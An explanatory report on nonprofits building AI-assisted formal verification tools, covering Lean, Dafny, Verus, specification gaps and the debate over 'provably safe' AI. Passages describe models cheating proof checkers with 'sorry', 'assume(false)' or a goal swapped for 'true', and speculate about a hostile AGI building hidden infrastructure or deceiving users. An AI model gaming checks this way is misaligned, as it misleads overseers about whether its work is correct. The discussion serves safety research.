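# Nonprofits and Focused Research Organizations Building AI-Assisted Verification Tools

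## Formal verification, AI provers and the focused research organization

Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking each step, that a program or design meets a precisely stated requirement. A proof covers every possible input, whereas testing checks only some of them. The method is decades old but still rare in practice because, until recently, people had to write the proofs by hand. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook et al.) cites a survey of 32 verified systems in real use. Even the largest had at most hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and they took dedicated teams of specialists several person-years. AI models can now write many of these proofs, and a few donation-funded nonprofits are building free tools that use this ability.

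Three organizations matter most here. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) develops Lean, an open-source language for writing both programs and proofs about them. It employs 20 engineers for this work, according to a June 2026 talk by the Lean team. The Beneficial AI Foundation, a nonprofit associated with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, measures how well AI models write verified code and works on verifying cryptographic software. Atlas Computing first worked on tools for writing specifications and now focuses on founding other organizations.

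### Specification, proof and kernel: the case of sorting

Before anyone can prove that a program sorts lists of numbers correctly, someone has to state precisely, in a formal language, what "sorted correctly" means. That statement is the specification. A first attempt might require only that, for every input, the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list has no two items out of order. The proof would be short and valid, but it would not show that the program sorts its input.

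A second condition repairs it: the output must contain the same items as the input. Even "the same items" needs care. If it means only that every number in the input turns up somewhere in the output and the other way round, a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 still passes. The usual condition is that the output is a permutation of the input, with each item appearing as often as before. In Lean the finished requirement looks roughly like this:

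```
theorem sort_correct : ∀ xs, Ordered (sort xs) ∧ Permutation (sort xs) xs
```

In English: for every list *xs*, the result of sorting *xs* is in order and is a permutation of *xs*.

In *Specifications in Practice*, a chapter of course notes, Sullivan works through a page-long proof that insertion sort is correct. Insertion sort sorts everything after the first item and then inserts the first item into its place. The proof follows the structure of the program. One lemma shows that inserting an item into an ordered list leaves the list ordered. If the new item is no larger than the current first item, it goes to the front and the order holds. Otherwise it goes somewhere further back, and the current first item is still no larger than anything behind it. Another lemma shows that inserting neither loses nor duplicates an item. The proof then uses induction to cover lists of every length.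 The empty list is already sorted, and if the method sorts a list correctly, the two lemmas show that it also sorts a list with one more item.

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI models write proofs and the computer checks them. One small component, the kernel, does the checking. Leonardo de Moura, who began Lean in 2013, is now the Lean FRO's chief architect and also works at Amazon Web Services. His university lecture *Lean* (2026) illustrates the checking with the claim that 3 is odd. A number *n* is odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*, so a proof has to supply the *k*. The kernel accepts a proof with *k* = 1 and rejects one with *k* = 2, which gives 5. Longer proofs have many more steps, and authors usually call tactics, small programs that search for the steps, instead of writing them out one at a time. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel,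 points out that nobody needs to trust the tactics, because the kernel still checks everything they produce.

The trusted base is everything that has to be right for a proof to mean what it appears to mean. For the sorting theorem, it includes the kernel, Lean's underlying logic, and the definitions of "ordered" and "permutation". In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura puts the kernel at a few thousand lines, short enough for one person to audit completely. Programmers have also written independent kernels in other languages as a cross-check, since kernels can have bugs, as Lean's did in 2026. Missing proofs are easier to overlook. Lean lets a placeholder called `sorry` stand in for a proof, and a theorem can look finished while something it depends on still contains one. The Lean reference manual describes a command that reveals these placeholders by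 listing every assumption behind a theorem. The compiler is also easier to overlook. The theorem is about the program as written in Lean, so anyone who runs the compiled version is also relying on the compiler to have translated it faithfully.

### Proof assistants and automated verifiers

Dafny and Verus are two widely used automated verifiers. Dafny is a programming language, while Verus works on programs in Rust, a language popular for security-critical code. In both, the programmer writes ordinary code and annotates it with what each function requires of its inputs and ensures about its result. The tool turns the code and annotations into verification conditions, which are logical statements that, if all of them hold, imply that the code meets its specification. It then passes them to an automatic solver for logical formulas, typically Z3, so in simple cases nobody has to write a proof.

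To verify a loop, the programmer has to supply an invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) gives the example of a function that searches an array for a key, position by position, and returns −1 if the key is absent. The invariant is that none of the positions searched so far holds the key. It must hold before the first pass, which it does because nothing has been searched yet. Each pass must preserve it, and once the loop has passed the end of the array, the invariant must imply that the key is not in the array.

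The tool also catches assumptions the programmer forgot to state. The guide to Verus has a function that multiplies by eight through repeated doubling, on integers that must lie between −128 and 127. Verus rejects it because doubling 100, for example, overflows the range. Verification succeeds only after the programmer adds a requirement that the input lie between −16 and 15. The programmer also has to help with proofs the solver can't find. For instance, Z3 usually cannot find a proof by induction, so the Verus user writes one as a recursive function.

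The convenience requires trusting more unverified software. Lean's tactics produce a proof that a small kernel can recheck. In *APAS-VERUS*, a 2026 talk on verifying a whole algorithms textbook, Brian Milnes notes that Z3 produces no such proof for Verus, and estimates the trusted base of Verus, Z3, Rust and its libraries at about two million lines. Nezamabadi and colleagues report that neither Dafny's verifier nor its compiler has a correctness proof, and that earlier researchers found soundness bugs in both. To show that this gap can be closed, they built a verification-condition generator and a compiler for part of the Dafny language and proved both correct.

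Comparing two million lines with a few thousand makes Lean look somewhat better than it should. Milnes's figure includes the Rust compiler and libraries, but the kernel's line count excludes Lean's own compiler, which a running Lean program needs. The two kinds of tool do still differ in how they check a *proof*.

De Moura, who also created the solver Z3, further complains that proofs relying on a solver's heuristics often break when the solver changes or when a developer rewords a specification without altering its meaning. Proof assistants, in turn, are slow on large programs. The Lean team concedes in its June talk that generating verification conditions inside a proof assistant "has not scaled so far", and much of the talk is about a new framework meant to fix this. Solver-based tools and proof assistants are also becoming less distinct. Velvet is a Dafny-style verifier built inside Lean,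 and Aeneas translates Rust programs into Lean so that people can prove theorems about them there.

### Why AI suits the work

Language models produce plausible text that is sometimes wrong. This is dangerous in ordinary programming, because a plausible bug can survive review. In proof writing, errors mainly waste computing time. A sound checker rejects every invalid proof, however unreliable the model is, and the model can use the error message to try again.

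Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, apply this to whole programs. Vericoding is their word for having an AI model write both the code and the proof that the code meets a given specification, as opposed to "vibe coding" from a description in plain English. Tegmark, a co-author, says in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that the human writes the specification, the AI does everything else, and the human needs only a small proof checker at the end. In the experiments, the model filled in the blanks in a file that contained a specification. A script then checked for cheating, and the verifier ran. If anything failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. On most tasks it had five attempts.

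The script looking for cheats was necessary because a model can get around the proof requirement. In Lean, it can write `sorry` where the proof should go. In Verus, it can write `assume(false)`, which makes the tool accept any claim, including 2 + 2 = 5. It can also try to replace the required result with "true", which every program satisfies. These tricks change what the tool checks without breaking its logic. For the same reason, the Lean manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones. It recommends that someone trustworthy write the theorem statements in a separate file, and that a tool called comparator then confirm that the submitted proofs establish exactly those statements.

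Milnes verified the textbook algorithms in about 160 days. AI agents did much of the writing, and the AI bill, which also covered an earlier unverified version, was under $7,000. Milnes compares the project's 0.64 person-years with 22.5 for seL4, an operating-system kernel verified in 2009, but the 35-fold ratio should not be taken at face value because textbook algorithms are far easier to verify than an operating system. A closer comparison comes from the Lean team's talk, which describes how Ilya Sergey at the National University of Singapore used Claude to help verify a safety checker for the smart-contract language Move. The work produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies.

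### Nothing comparable checks the specification

A checker can reject a bad proof but not a bad specification, because it has nothing to compare the specification with. The author's intent exists only in the author's head or, at best, in a document in ordinary language. According to the Lean manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

The empty-list problem occurs in real projects. Microsoft researchers had AI agents write verified versions of the algorithms in a standard textbook. In *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, Swamy and Lahiri (2026) then had agents test the specifications on tiny examples. For sorting, the agent had to prove, using only what the specification guarantees, that sorting 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. If the specification is too weak, no such proof exists. The specifications for 8 of the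 52 algorithms had gaps. One was for a hash table, a structure for storing items, where an insertion may fail if the table is full. The specification did not restrict *when* an insertion may fail, so a routine that always failed would have satisfied it. The worst case was Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest set of links connecting every point in a network. Its specification constrained little more than the sizes of some arrays and a few boundary values, so wrong answers satisfied it.

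The agents later repaired these gaps, with criticism from Swamy and Lahiri. The two decline to call the other 44 specifications sound, since small examples exercise only part of a specification. They also see a risk that an agent writing both the specification and the test will fit the specification to the test, although they had not observed this. Bursuc and colleagues also found flawed specifications when they inspected samples of successful vericoding solutions by hand. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original.

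In a much-cited result from early 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. Claude then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original (for data under one gibibyte, in the first version). That theorem alone would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that both copy their input unchanged. The Lean version also passed zlib's existing test suite, which rules this out, so the assurance rests partly on ordinary testing.

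When a slow but obviously correct program exists, de Moura suggests using it as the specification for a faster one. In one demonstration, de Moura wrote three lines defining an operation on tree-shaped data, and an AI produced 70 lines containing a more efficient version and a proof that the two always give the same result. This approach helps less with a voting system or an AI safety monitor, where, as de Moura acknowledges, the specification encodes values and people may disagree about what "correct" means.

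Someone also has to read all these specifications. Milnes, who reads the specifications but not the proofs, still counts about a third of the verified project's lines as needing human review. By that count, AI has moved the bottleneck to reviewing specifications, which is why some of the field's funding goes to tools for writing and checking them.

### The focused research organization

Proof checkers and proof libraries are useful to many people but hard to make money from if they are free. De Moura also argues that no single company should control them, because a firm that sells both the AI that writes the code and the tool that checks it has a conflict of interest.

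A focused research organization, or FRO, is a nonprofit team with a fixed term and a defined engineering goal, set up to build a public research tool. Convergent Research, a nonprofit that Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded in 2021, is the main promoter of the idea. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025) write that they envisioned the first FROs with 10 to 30 full-time staff, budgets of $20–50 million and terms of three to seven years. They argue that university science does not supply the sustained engineering teamwork such tools need, and that venture investors have little incentive to fund tools anyone may use. Because its term is fixed, each FRO has to plan for its end, when its work may pass to a permanent foundation, a government body or a company.

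The field notes list nine FROs, on subjects from brain mapping to ocean carbon storage. The Lean FRO is the only one in mathematics, and the only one of the three organizations discussed here that appears on the list. Convergent picked out Lean early, on a hunch that missing infrastructure in mathematics would have large effects elsewhere. According to Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* page, the organization formed in July 2023 with a five-year mission that includes making Lean self-sustaining in the long run.

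FROs have recruited enough good scientists, including former chairs of university departments, though large technology companies still outbid them for some senior posts. The founders had feared that too few scientists would give up academic freedom and job security, or the chance of a fortune in company shares, to build infrastructure in a tight-knit team.

Convergent had more trouble with milestones. It first copied the American defence research agency DARPA by writing numerical targets into its proposals years ahead, but research did not keep to the schedule. Start-up measures such as revenue or user growth fitted no better. FROs now work towards a fixed overall aim, with near-term goals that the team revises several times a year. Some scientist-founders also struggled to decide quickly or to release work before it felt perfect, so Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires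 from industry. Raising money midway through a project proved especially hard, so Convergent tries to secure as much of the budget as possible at the start. The founders also learned that a working prototype does not spread by itself, and that an FRO has to build a user base much as a company would.

These judgements come from the founders, who are still seeking funders for the model, and the essay names no FRO that failed. Their admissions are therefore probably more informative than the successes they report. When a team changes its milestones several times a year, outsiders such as donors can compare its promises with its results only if it has published each version of its plans.

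## The argument that verified software makes AI less dangerous

Proving programs correct is useful whether or not it makes AI less dangerous. The best-known argument that it does is *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had argued for provably safe technology for a decade. He and Tegmark argue that people can be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts at any task, only if they build it, and the machines around it, to provably meet specified requirements.

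The argument starts from the premise that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, yet the checker for Metamath, an older proof system, is 300 lines of Python. A simple, trusted machine can therefore check the work of even a superintelligent AI. AI can also speed up the search by guessing good intermediate steps. If a proof is 40 symbols long and each symbol has two options, there are about a trillion candidates. A prover that guesses the right halfway point can search for two proofs of 20 symbols instead, with about two million candidates in total.

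Tegmark and Omohundro want to build such checks into the physical world. Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. They propose secure hardware that would require a proof of safety at every stage. Without one, the DNA synthesizer would not run, the drones would not fly, and the chips would not execute the AI program.

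The manifesto combines four ways verification might reduce the danger, and each depends on different premises. Developers could use proofs to remove the flaws that AI attackers exploit. They could reject AI-written code that comes without a proof. They could replace a neural network with verified code that does the same job. They could also try to prove that an AI system will not cause harm in the physical world. The three nonprofits work mostly on securing software and checking AI-written code, but the manifesto's largest promises depend on replacing neural networks and proving things about the physical world.

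### Why "the only path"

In the manifesto's subtitle, Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". Their argument for this begins with Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. Since computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful enough AI may find.

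For a fully described computer, this is correct, and showing it doesn't require Gödel. Someone could in principle list every state the machine can reach and check that none is unsafe, and the finished list would be a proof. But one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A proof can therefore exist but be too long to find or store, so failing to find one does not show that the system has a flaw. For a physical system, the axioms describe only a model of it, so a property may be unprovable because the axioms left something out.

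In 2024 Omohundro complained that readers had the implication backwards. He and Tegmark meant that if a system guarantees a property, a proof of it exists, and that writing the proof down has many benefits "if it is practical". They did not mean that formal methods could guarantee any property someone might want. The claim as he explains it is easier to defend, but it no longer shows that written proofs are the only path to safety. They accept that infrastructure could be safe without anyone having written the proofs. They want proofs because an intelligent adversary can manipulate beliefs and fake any other kind of evidence.

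### Software that AI attackers cannot break

The most modest proposal is to secure ordinary software before AI systems, or people using them, attack it. The manifesto cites security flaws in programs as basic as ssh, which administrators use to log in to remote computers. It also notes that for 15 years the code meant to prevent unauthorized launches of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. Better security would also improve AI safety directly by making powerful models harder to steal.

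Omohundro also emphasized this when challenged in 2024, writing that software must have no security holes and cryptography must withstand mathematical attack. He wanted designers to specify a class of adversary and then prove that no adversary in that class can break a given safety rule, such as "never leak a cryptographic key".

One premise is that AI can produce such proofs for real software at a tolerable cost. This was a forecast in 2023 and now has strong support. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs about the code behind the messaging app Signal. According to *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), those proofs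 rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. Companies also use verification in production. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes how Amazon verifies key components of its Nitro Isolation Engine, part of its cloud computing service.

Another premise is that the proved properties cover the attacks that matter. Whether they do varies from case to case. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so the break-in would succeed even though the theorem holds. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to persuade, bribe and blackmail people, which is why they also want secure hardware to enforce the rules for the most dangerous actions.

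The owners of vulnerable systems would also have to install the verified replacements. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), a survey of people in industry and academia, notes that industrial adoption remains limited even though verification has worked in several large projects. Making proofs easier to produce should help, but replacing old systems and working out what they were supposed to do would still take time and money.

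Even complete success in securing software would leave some dangers. In the 2024 discussion, a critic pointed out that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden and ignore everyone else's. Omohundro called this "potentially huge". His long-term designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before that would be the riskiest. Securing software therefore removes some ways an AI could do harm, but it doesn't change what the AI would try to do.

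In a 2026 survey, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving asked formal methods practitioners how important and how tractable applications to AI safety are. Practitioners are well placed to judge whether a proof is feasible, but they may know less about whether the proved property would stop a dangerous AI. They may also rate formal methods more highly than outsiders would, because they have built careers on them.

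### Accepting AI-written code only with a proof

Vericoding, described above, can also serve as a safety measure. It builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. In that approach, a program comes with a proof that it will follow certain rules, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to code from an AI that may be hostile as well as unreliable, since a valid proof holds whatever the AI intended.

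Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) used the same reasoning in a 2026 call for projects on AI and cybersecurity. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), ARIA wrote in the call that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

Language models wrote all the code in Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library. The code is in assembly language, which is fast but hard for people to review. For each algorithm, a Lean proof shows that the assembly computes what the specification requires on a given type of processor. The proofs also show that the code runs in constant time, so its running time does not depend on secret data. A specification that covered only the program's output would not be enough, because an attacker who can measure small differences in timing may be able to work out a key even if every output is correct.

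Developers of a cryptography library can consult decades of research on which properties to require. It is much harder to specify that a program will do no harm elsewhere. A participant in the 2024 discussion imagined trying to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in some database server on the internet. Each message the program sends might be harmless by itself, and only a particular sequence would cause damage. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might reach, including bugs that nobody has found. A ban on all outside contact would be easier to specify, but it would make most programs useless.

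The check also covers only programs submitted to it, not the emails an AI agent writes, the advice it gives or its negotiations with people. There is usually no theorem to prove about an email. Tegmark and Omohundro want governments to require that all sufficiently powerful hardware run only code that comes with a proof of compliance. They compare this to drug regulation, which requires a company to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Such a rule would take worldwide agreement among chipmakers and governments. They argue that it is desirable but don't explain how to bring it about.

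### Replacing a neural network with verified code

The systems that cause most concern are neural networks, which consist of billions of learned numbers and have no readable source code. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of these networks are "far too messy" for easy verification. They therefore expect the powerful systems people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks. Networks would do the learning, and ordinary verified programs would then replace them.

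According to the manifesto, neural networks are powerful because of how they learn. Training can adjust each of the network's numbers slightly in whichever direction reduces the error, whereas a search through all possible Python programs has no such guide. This advantage no longer matters once training is over. If someone could extract the algorithm the network has learned, a conventional program might run it just as fast.

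Tegmark and Omohundro suggest two ways to extract what a neural network has learned. A language model could write out what it has learned as code, much as a physicist turns an intuition about falling objects into an equation. They concede that this may require an AI that is already at the level of AGI, by which time it could be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could examine the first one's network directly, using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the numbers inside a network produce its behaviour. To measure progress, they propose generating training data from a known algorithm, such as a verified sorting program in Dafny. Researchers would train a network on the data, then test whether an interpretability tool could recover the algorithm from the network alone.

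Their claim that learning and execution are separate is plausible, but there is much less support for the premise that a large network contains an algorithm compact enough to extract and verify. The paper's evidence is that researchers had found recurring circuits in language models and could sometimes split a model into modules, which does not show that a whole model can be converted into code. In 2024 Omohundro made a narrower claim, that it is often possible to distill a network's behaviour on a particular task into simple code with provable properties.

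Specifying what the new program should do is also difficult. For a sorting network, the theorem from the previous section would be enough, but nobody has a comparable definition of a good translation or a wise answer. That is a large part of why developers train networks for such tasks. They could instead require the new program to behave exactly like the network, but then it would reproduce the network's faults.

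Current projects tend to verify the software that runs a neural network rather than the network itself. The ARIA-funded project Keystone, which involves researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL, aims to build verified software for serving language models to users. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* notes that this task has an unusually clean specification, because each next token, or piece of text, is a well-defined mathematical function of the model's weights and the preceding text. Researchers at Columbia University and the security company CertiK work at a lower level, on the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics chips. According to *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* (Sutter, 2026), their tool TensorLean proved 83 of 149 program instances correct and exposed 38 bugs.

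Such proofs can rule out certain errors and some forms of tampering. They guarantee that the computer runs the model faithfully, but they don't stop a model that has learned to deceive its users from doing so.

### Proofs about the physical world

The virus example requires proofs about what machines, molecules and people will do, as well as correct software. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) criticizes this part of the programme at length. It also criticizes *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper in which Dalrymple and colleagues generalized the idea. Their scheme combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that checks an AI's plans against both. Omohundro replied to Dickson in a long public discussion, agreeing with most of the specific points but drawing different conclusions.

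Dickson's main objection is that the world is too hard to model. Suppose a DNA synthesizer had to prove that a sequence was harmless to people. Predicting precisely what a new virus does would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes of simulated time in a single, deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. For disinformation, it is not even clear what the model should contain, since a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context.

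Omohundro answered that physicists do have a complete set of rules for everyday conditions. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. Engineers have simpler models and design rules, and some researchers are already translating such models into Lean. Critics replied that knowing the equations doesn't mean being able to solve them. One argued that nobody could work out in detail how water freezes from quantum field theory without repeatedly consulting experiments. Another participant defended Omohundro's account of the physics but added that the critics were probably right about formal verification.

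Omohundro had a better answer: engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones so that the safety proof is easy. One commenter accused Dickson of attacking a straw man, because advocates had also proposed a narrower goal, a synthesizer that provably cannot make specific pathogens. If the machine compares each order with a fixed list, that is mostly a claim about software, and a proof looks feasible. But the list would not include a pathogen that an AI had just invented. Dickson's reading was also fair to the manifesto, which says that AI for biochemical design would not synthesize anything unless it was "provably safe for humans".

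Dickson next argues that even a perfect model would need accurate data about the starting conditions. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain one-millionth the size of the whole. The mapping took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, which people still had to correct by hand.

Omohundro's reply was about computation, but it also bears on data. He said that simulating a system step by step is only one way to prove something about it. His example was a weight on an ideal spring. Its total energy *E* never changes, so if the spring has stiffness *k*, the weight can never move further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting point. To use this bound, an engineer needs an upper limit on the starting energy, but not the weight's exact position or speed. The manifesto adds that designers could compare readings from several sensors in case an attacker has altered one.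 These are good answers for a machine that engineers have kept simple. A critic doubted that anything as complex as a neural network obeys such a simple law. Omohundro accepted that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail, but said that people could still constrain them and prove that they stay within the constraints.

Dickson's third point is that a proof about a model is not a proof about the world. Engineers ruled out certain bugs by verifying software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a software-testing library, similarly argues in the talk *Formal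 Verification is Overrated* that a correctness proof closes only the gap between the specification and the program. It leaves the gap between the property people want and the specification, and the gap between the program and reality.

Omohundro allowed for this gap. He expected a superintelligent adversary to look for flaws in our physical theories, and wanted systems that could detect attempts to push them beyond the conditions their models cover. Tegmark and Omohundro had already listed bounding the errors in physical models as an open challenge. So the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate enough. Engineers routinely accept such conditions, but the manifesto promised safety against an opponent who would search for places where the model fails.

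Finally, Dickson asks how users can know that their machine matches the one described in the proof. A factory may have made a mistake, or someone may have added a back door. Tegmark and Omohundro take this threat seriously and cite a demonstration in which researchers hid a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction slowly charged the capacitor until it gave an attacker access. Their remedies include protected factories, hardware that is easy to inspect and sensors that erase secret keys when they detect tampering. Dickson replies that verifying such proofs would require intensive and continuous inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

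Dickson has the stronger argument about the physical world so far. He points out that no engineered system has a proof of the kind the manifesto describes, and Omohundro responded with designs and research projects instead of an example. The two disagree much less about software. Dickson thinks it is worth continuing to verify the code of AI systems, especially since they may soon run power plants and water treatment works.

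### Preparing before provers become strong

Dickson also doubted that better AI would solve these problems in time. AI might become good at proving theorems, but modelling and specification are harder, and by Dickson's estimate human experts have already spent millions of hours on them. If that work requires a superintelligent AI, verification would not be ready before the danger it was meant to prevent.

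Omohundro's response was to start early on the models and specifications that AI would need, rather than on the safe systems themselves. In *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 post with Ben Goldhaber, he noted that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level within about two years. A team might then spend a year building a safe controller for an industrial process, only for an AI to produce a verified version in an afternoon.

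The post lists 14 kinds of project. Several would produce reusable specifications, or translate between proof languages so that a Dafny programmer could use theorems from Lean. Others would formally describe the rules of mechanical engineering, or build small demonstration networks secured from the hardware up. Goldhaber and Omohundro also had a political reason for starting early. They argued that societies usually act after a disaster, so a major AI-powered cyberattack would create sudden demand for secure infrastructure, and someone should have a plan ready.

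The forecast about provers has held up well, as the work on Signal and the 123 libraries shows, but the post's optimistic scenario has not. In that scenario, a specially trained model would spread widely in 2025, people would feed it their existing code and documents, and the world's software vulnerabilities would "rapidly disappear". Strong provers alone were not enough to bring this about, which supports the advice to work on specifications. The post also seems to have underestimated how long it takes to decide what software should do and to replace what is already running.

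Some readers thought the preparation would take too long. One who had experience in cryptography said researchers had needed decades to define much simpler security concepts, and asked why defining whole classes of AI attack would go faster. Omohundro replied that the modest early projects were a necessary first step, because no one could trust an automatically enforced agreement unless it ran on unbreakable hardware and correct software.

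Another critic offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, against some of the projects. The critic supported research on formal verification but had declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, thinking it too dismissive of other methods. One of these projects was a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. The designers would have to model the lock, the tools and every way of using them, and then manufacture a lock that matched the model. The critic predicted that nobody would try, that the attempt would fail in design or manufacture, or that someone would pick the lock. One of the paper's co-authors wanted to take the bet, which was to be settled by the end of 2026.

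## The Lean Focused Research Organization: goals and roadmaps

Goldhaber and Omohundro, who advise preparing for strong provers, assume that somebody will maintain the proof assistants those provers use. The Lean FRO, founded in July 2023 by Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich, now its head of engineering, does this for Lean. Its roadmaps are engineering plans for turning a research project into software that mathematicians and companies can depend on, and they hardly mention the dangers of advanced AI. The Lean FRO publishes its plans and its code, so outsiders can compare much of what it promised with what it delivered.

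### A five-year mission

According to the Lean FRO's *About* page, Lean's users finished moving Mathlib, their shared library of mathematics, from Lean 3 to Lean 4 in the month the organization started. Mathlib was the hardest test of Lean's ability to scale. It had 1.56 million lines by June 2024 and has since passed 2.2 million. Changing a basic definition can require Lean to recheck much of what depends on it.

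The Lean FRO announced itself in *Mission* (2023), which named scalability, usability and proof automation as the main problems and set a five-year term for moving Lean "towards self-sustainability". Its year 1 roadmap, covering August 2023 to July 2024, describes this as finding long-term funding and community support, and eventually becoming a foundation like those behind Rust and Linux. Those nonprofits collect membership fees from companies that rely on the software. If Lean followed their example, companies would be paying for its upkeep by the time the term ends in 2028, instead of the philanthropists who pay for most of it now.

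Volunteers could not easily take over from the paid staff. The year 1 roadmap marks several central parts of Lean as unsuitable for outside contributors, because changing them safely requires deep knowledge of the system. A foundation would therefore still need money for specialists. The roadmaps for year 3 and the first half of year 4 don't mention a foundation or long-term funding. The later roadmap runs to February 2027, which leaves about 17 months for a transition. Amazon and the AI company Harmonic both announced donations in 2026, but a donation does not commit a company to keep paying.

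### What the Lean FRO promised and delivered

The first roadmap listed more than 20 pieces of work, some planned to start in later years. It also set five measures of progress: monthly users, university courses, packages, the time needed to check a million lines, and the "overhead factor". The overhead factor is the length of a proof in Lean divided by its length in ordinary prose. It was often above 20, and the Lean FRO wanted to bring it down to 5 or less.

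A year later, *Lean FRO Year 1 in Review* reported 49% more monthly users, 89% more courses and 372% more packages. Checking time had been harder to improve. The overhead factor proved impossible to calculate reliably, so nobody can say whether the Lean FRO met its main numerical target for proof automation. The team also admitted that it had been slow to respond to new users' problems and had not finished the reference manual. Later talks give the number of installations instead of monthly users. Installations had passed 250,000 by June 2026, but that figure includes people who tried Lean once and gave up.

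Talks, release notes and later roadmaps show what happened to the plans for year 2 (which ended in July 2025) and year 3 (which ended in July 2026).

| Goal | When planned | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir, the package registry | Year 1 | Online since year 1 | Delivered |
| Shared store of prebuilt files | Year 1, again in year 2 | New system in 2025; its use for Mathlib still a goal for 2026 | Late |
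| Reference manual | Year 1, again in year 2 | Available by October 2025 | Late |
| `bv_decide`, for proofs about bits | Year 2 | In Lean since October 2024 | Delivered |
| `grind`, for general proof automation | Year 2 | In Lean since August 2025 | Delivered, two weeks late |
| New code generator | Year 2, if time allowed | In the same release as `grind` | Delivered |
| Module system, to avoid needless rechecking | Year 2 | Groundwork in June 2025, available by that October | Late |
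| HTTP server library | Year 2, again in year 3 | Available by January 2026 | Late |
| Chat assistant in the VS Code editor | Year 2 | Missing from the year 3 plan | Apparently dropped |
| Release candidate for standard library 1.0 | Year 3 | Core modules due to be only "close to stabilization" by February 2027 | Late |
| Code formatter | Year 1 list, promised for year 3 | Now due by February 2027 | Late |
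| New notation for verifying step-by-step programs | Year 3 | Partly available; the rest due by February 2027 | Late |
| Counterexample generator | Year 3 | Still a goal in January 2026; missing from the year 4 plan | Unclear |
| Faster memory handling in compiled programs | Year 3 | Coding to begin in 2027 | Late |
| Debugger | Year 1 list, to start in year 2 or 3 | No investment "at this time" | Dropped |

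The Lean FRO did well on its hardest technical goals in Year 2. It delivered a new code generator, which it had promised only "bandwidth-permitting" in that year's roadmap. The code generator turns Lean source into programs that run, so a better one can also speed up the proof tools that users write in Lean. The Lean FRO (2025) released Lean 4.22 on 15 August 2025 and presented it as the culmination of the year's plan. The module system took longer. In its June release notes, *Lean 4.20.0* (2025), the Lean FRO described only groundwork for the system, but that October Breitner (2025) listed it among the past year's achievements in *Report from the FRO*.

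These changes halved the memory needed to open all of Mathlib, from 6 gigabytes to 3, according to *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026). Together, six releases cut the number of processor instructions needed to build Mathlib by about 21%. The largest single saving, 8.1%, came from Jovan Gerbscheid, a contributor from outside the organization.

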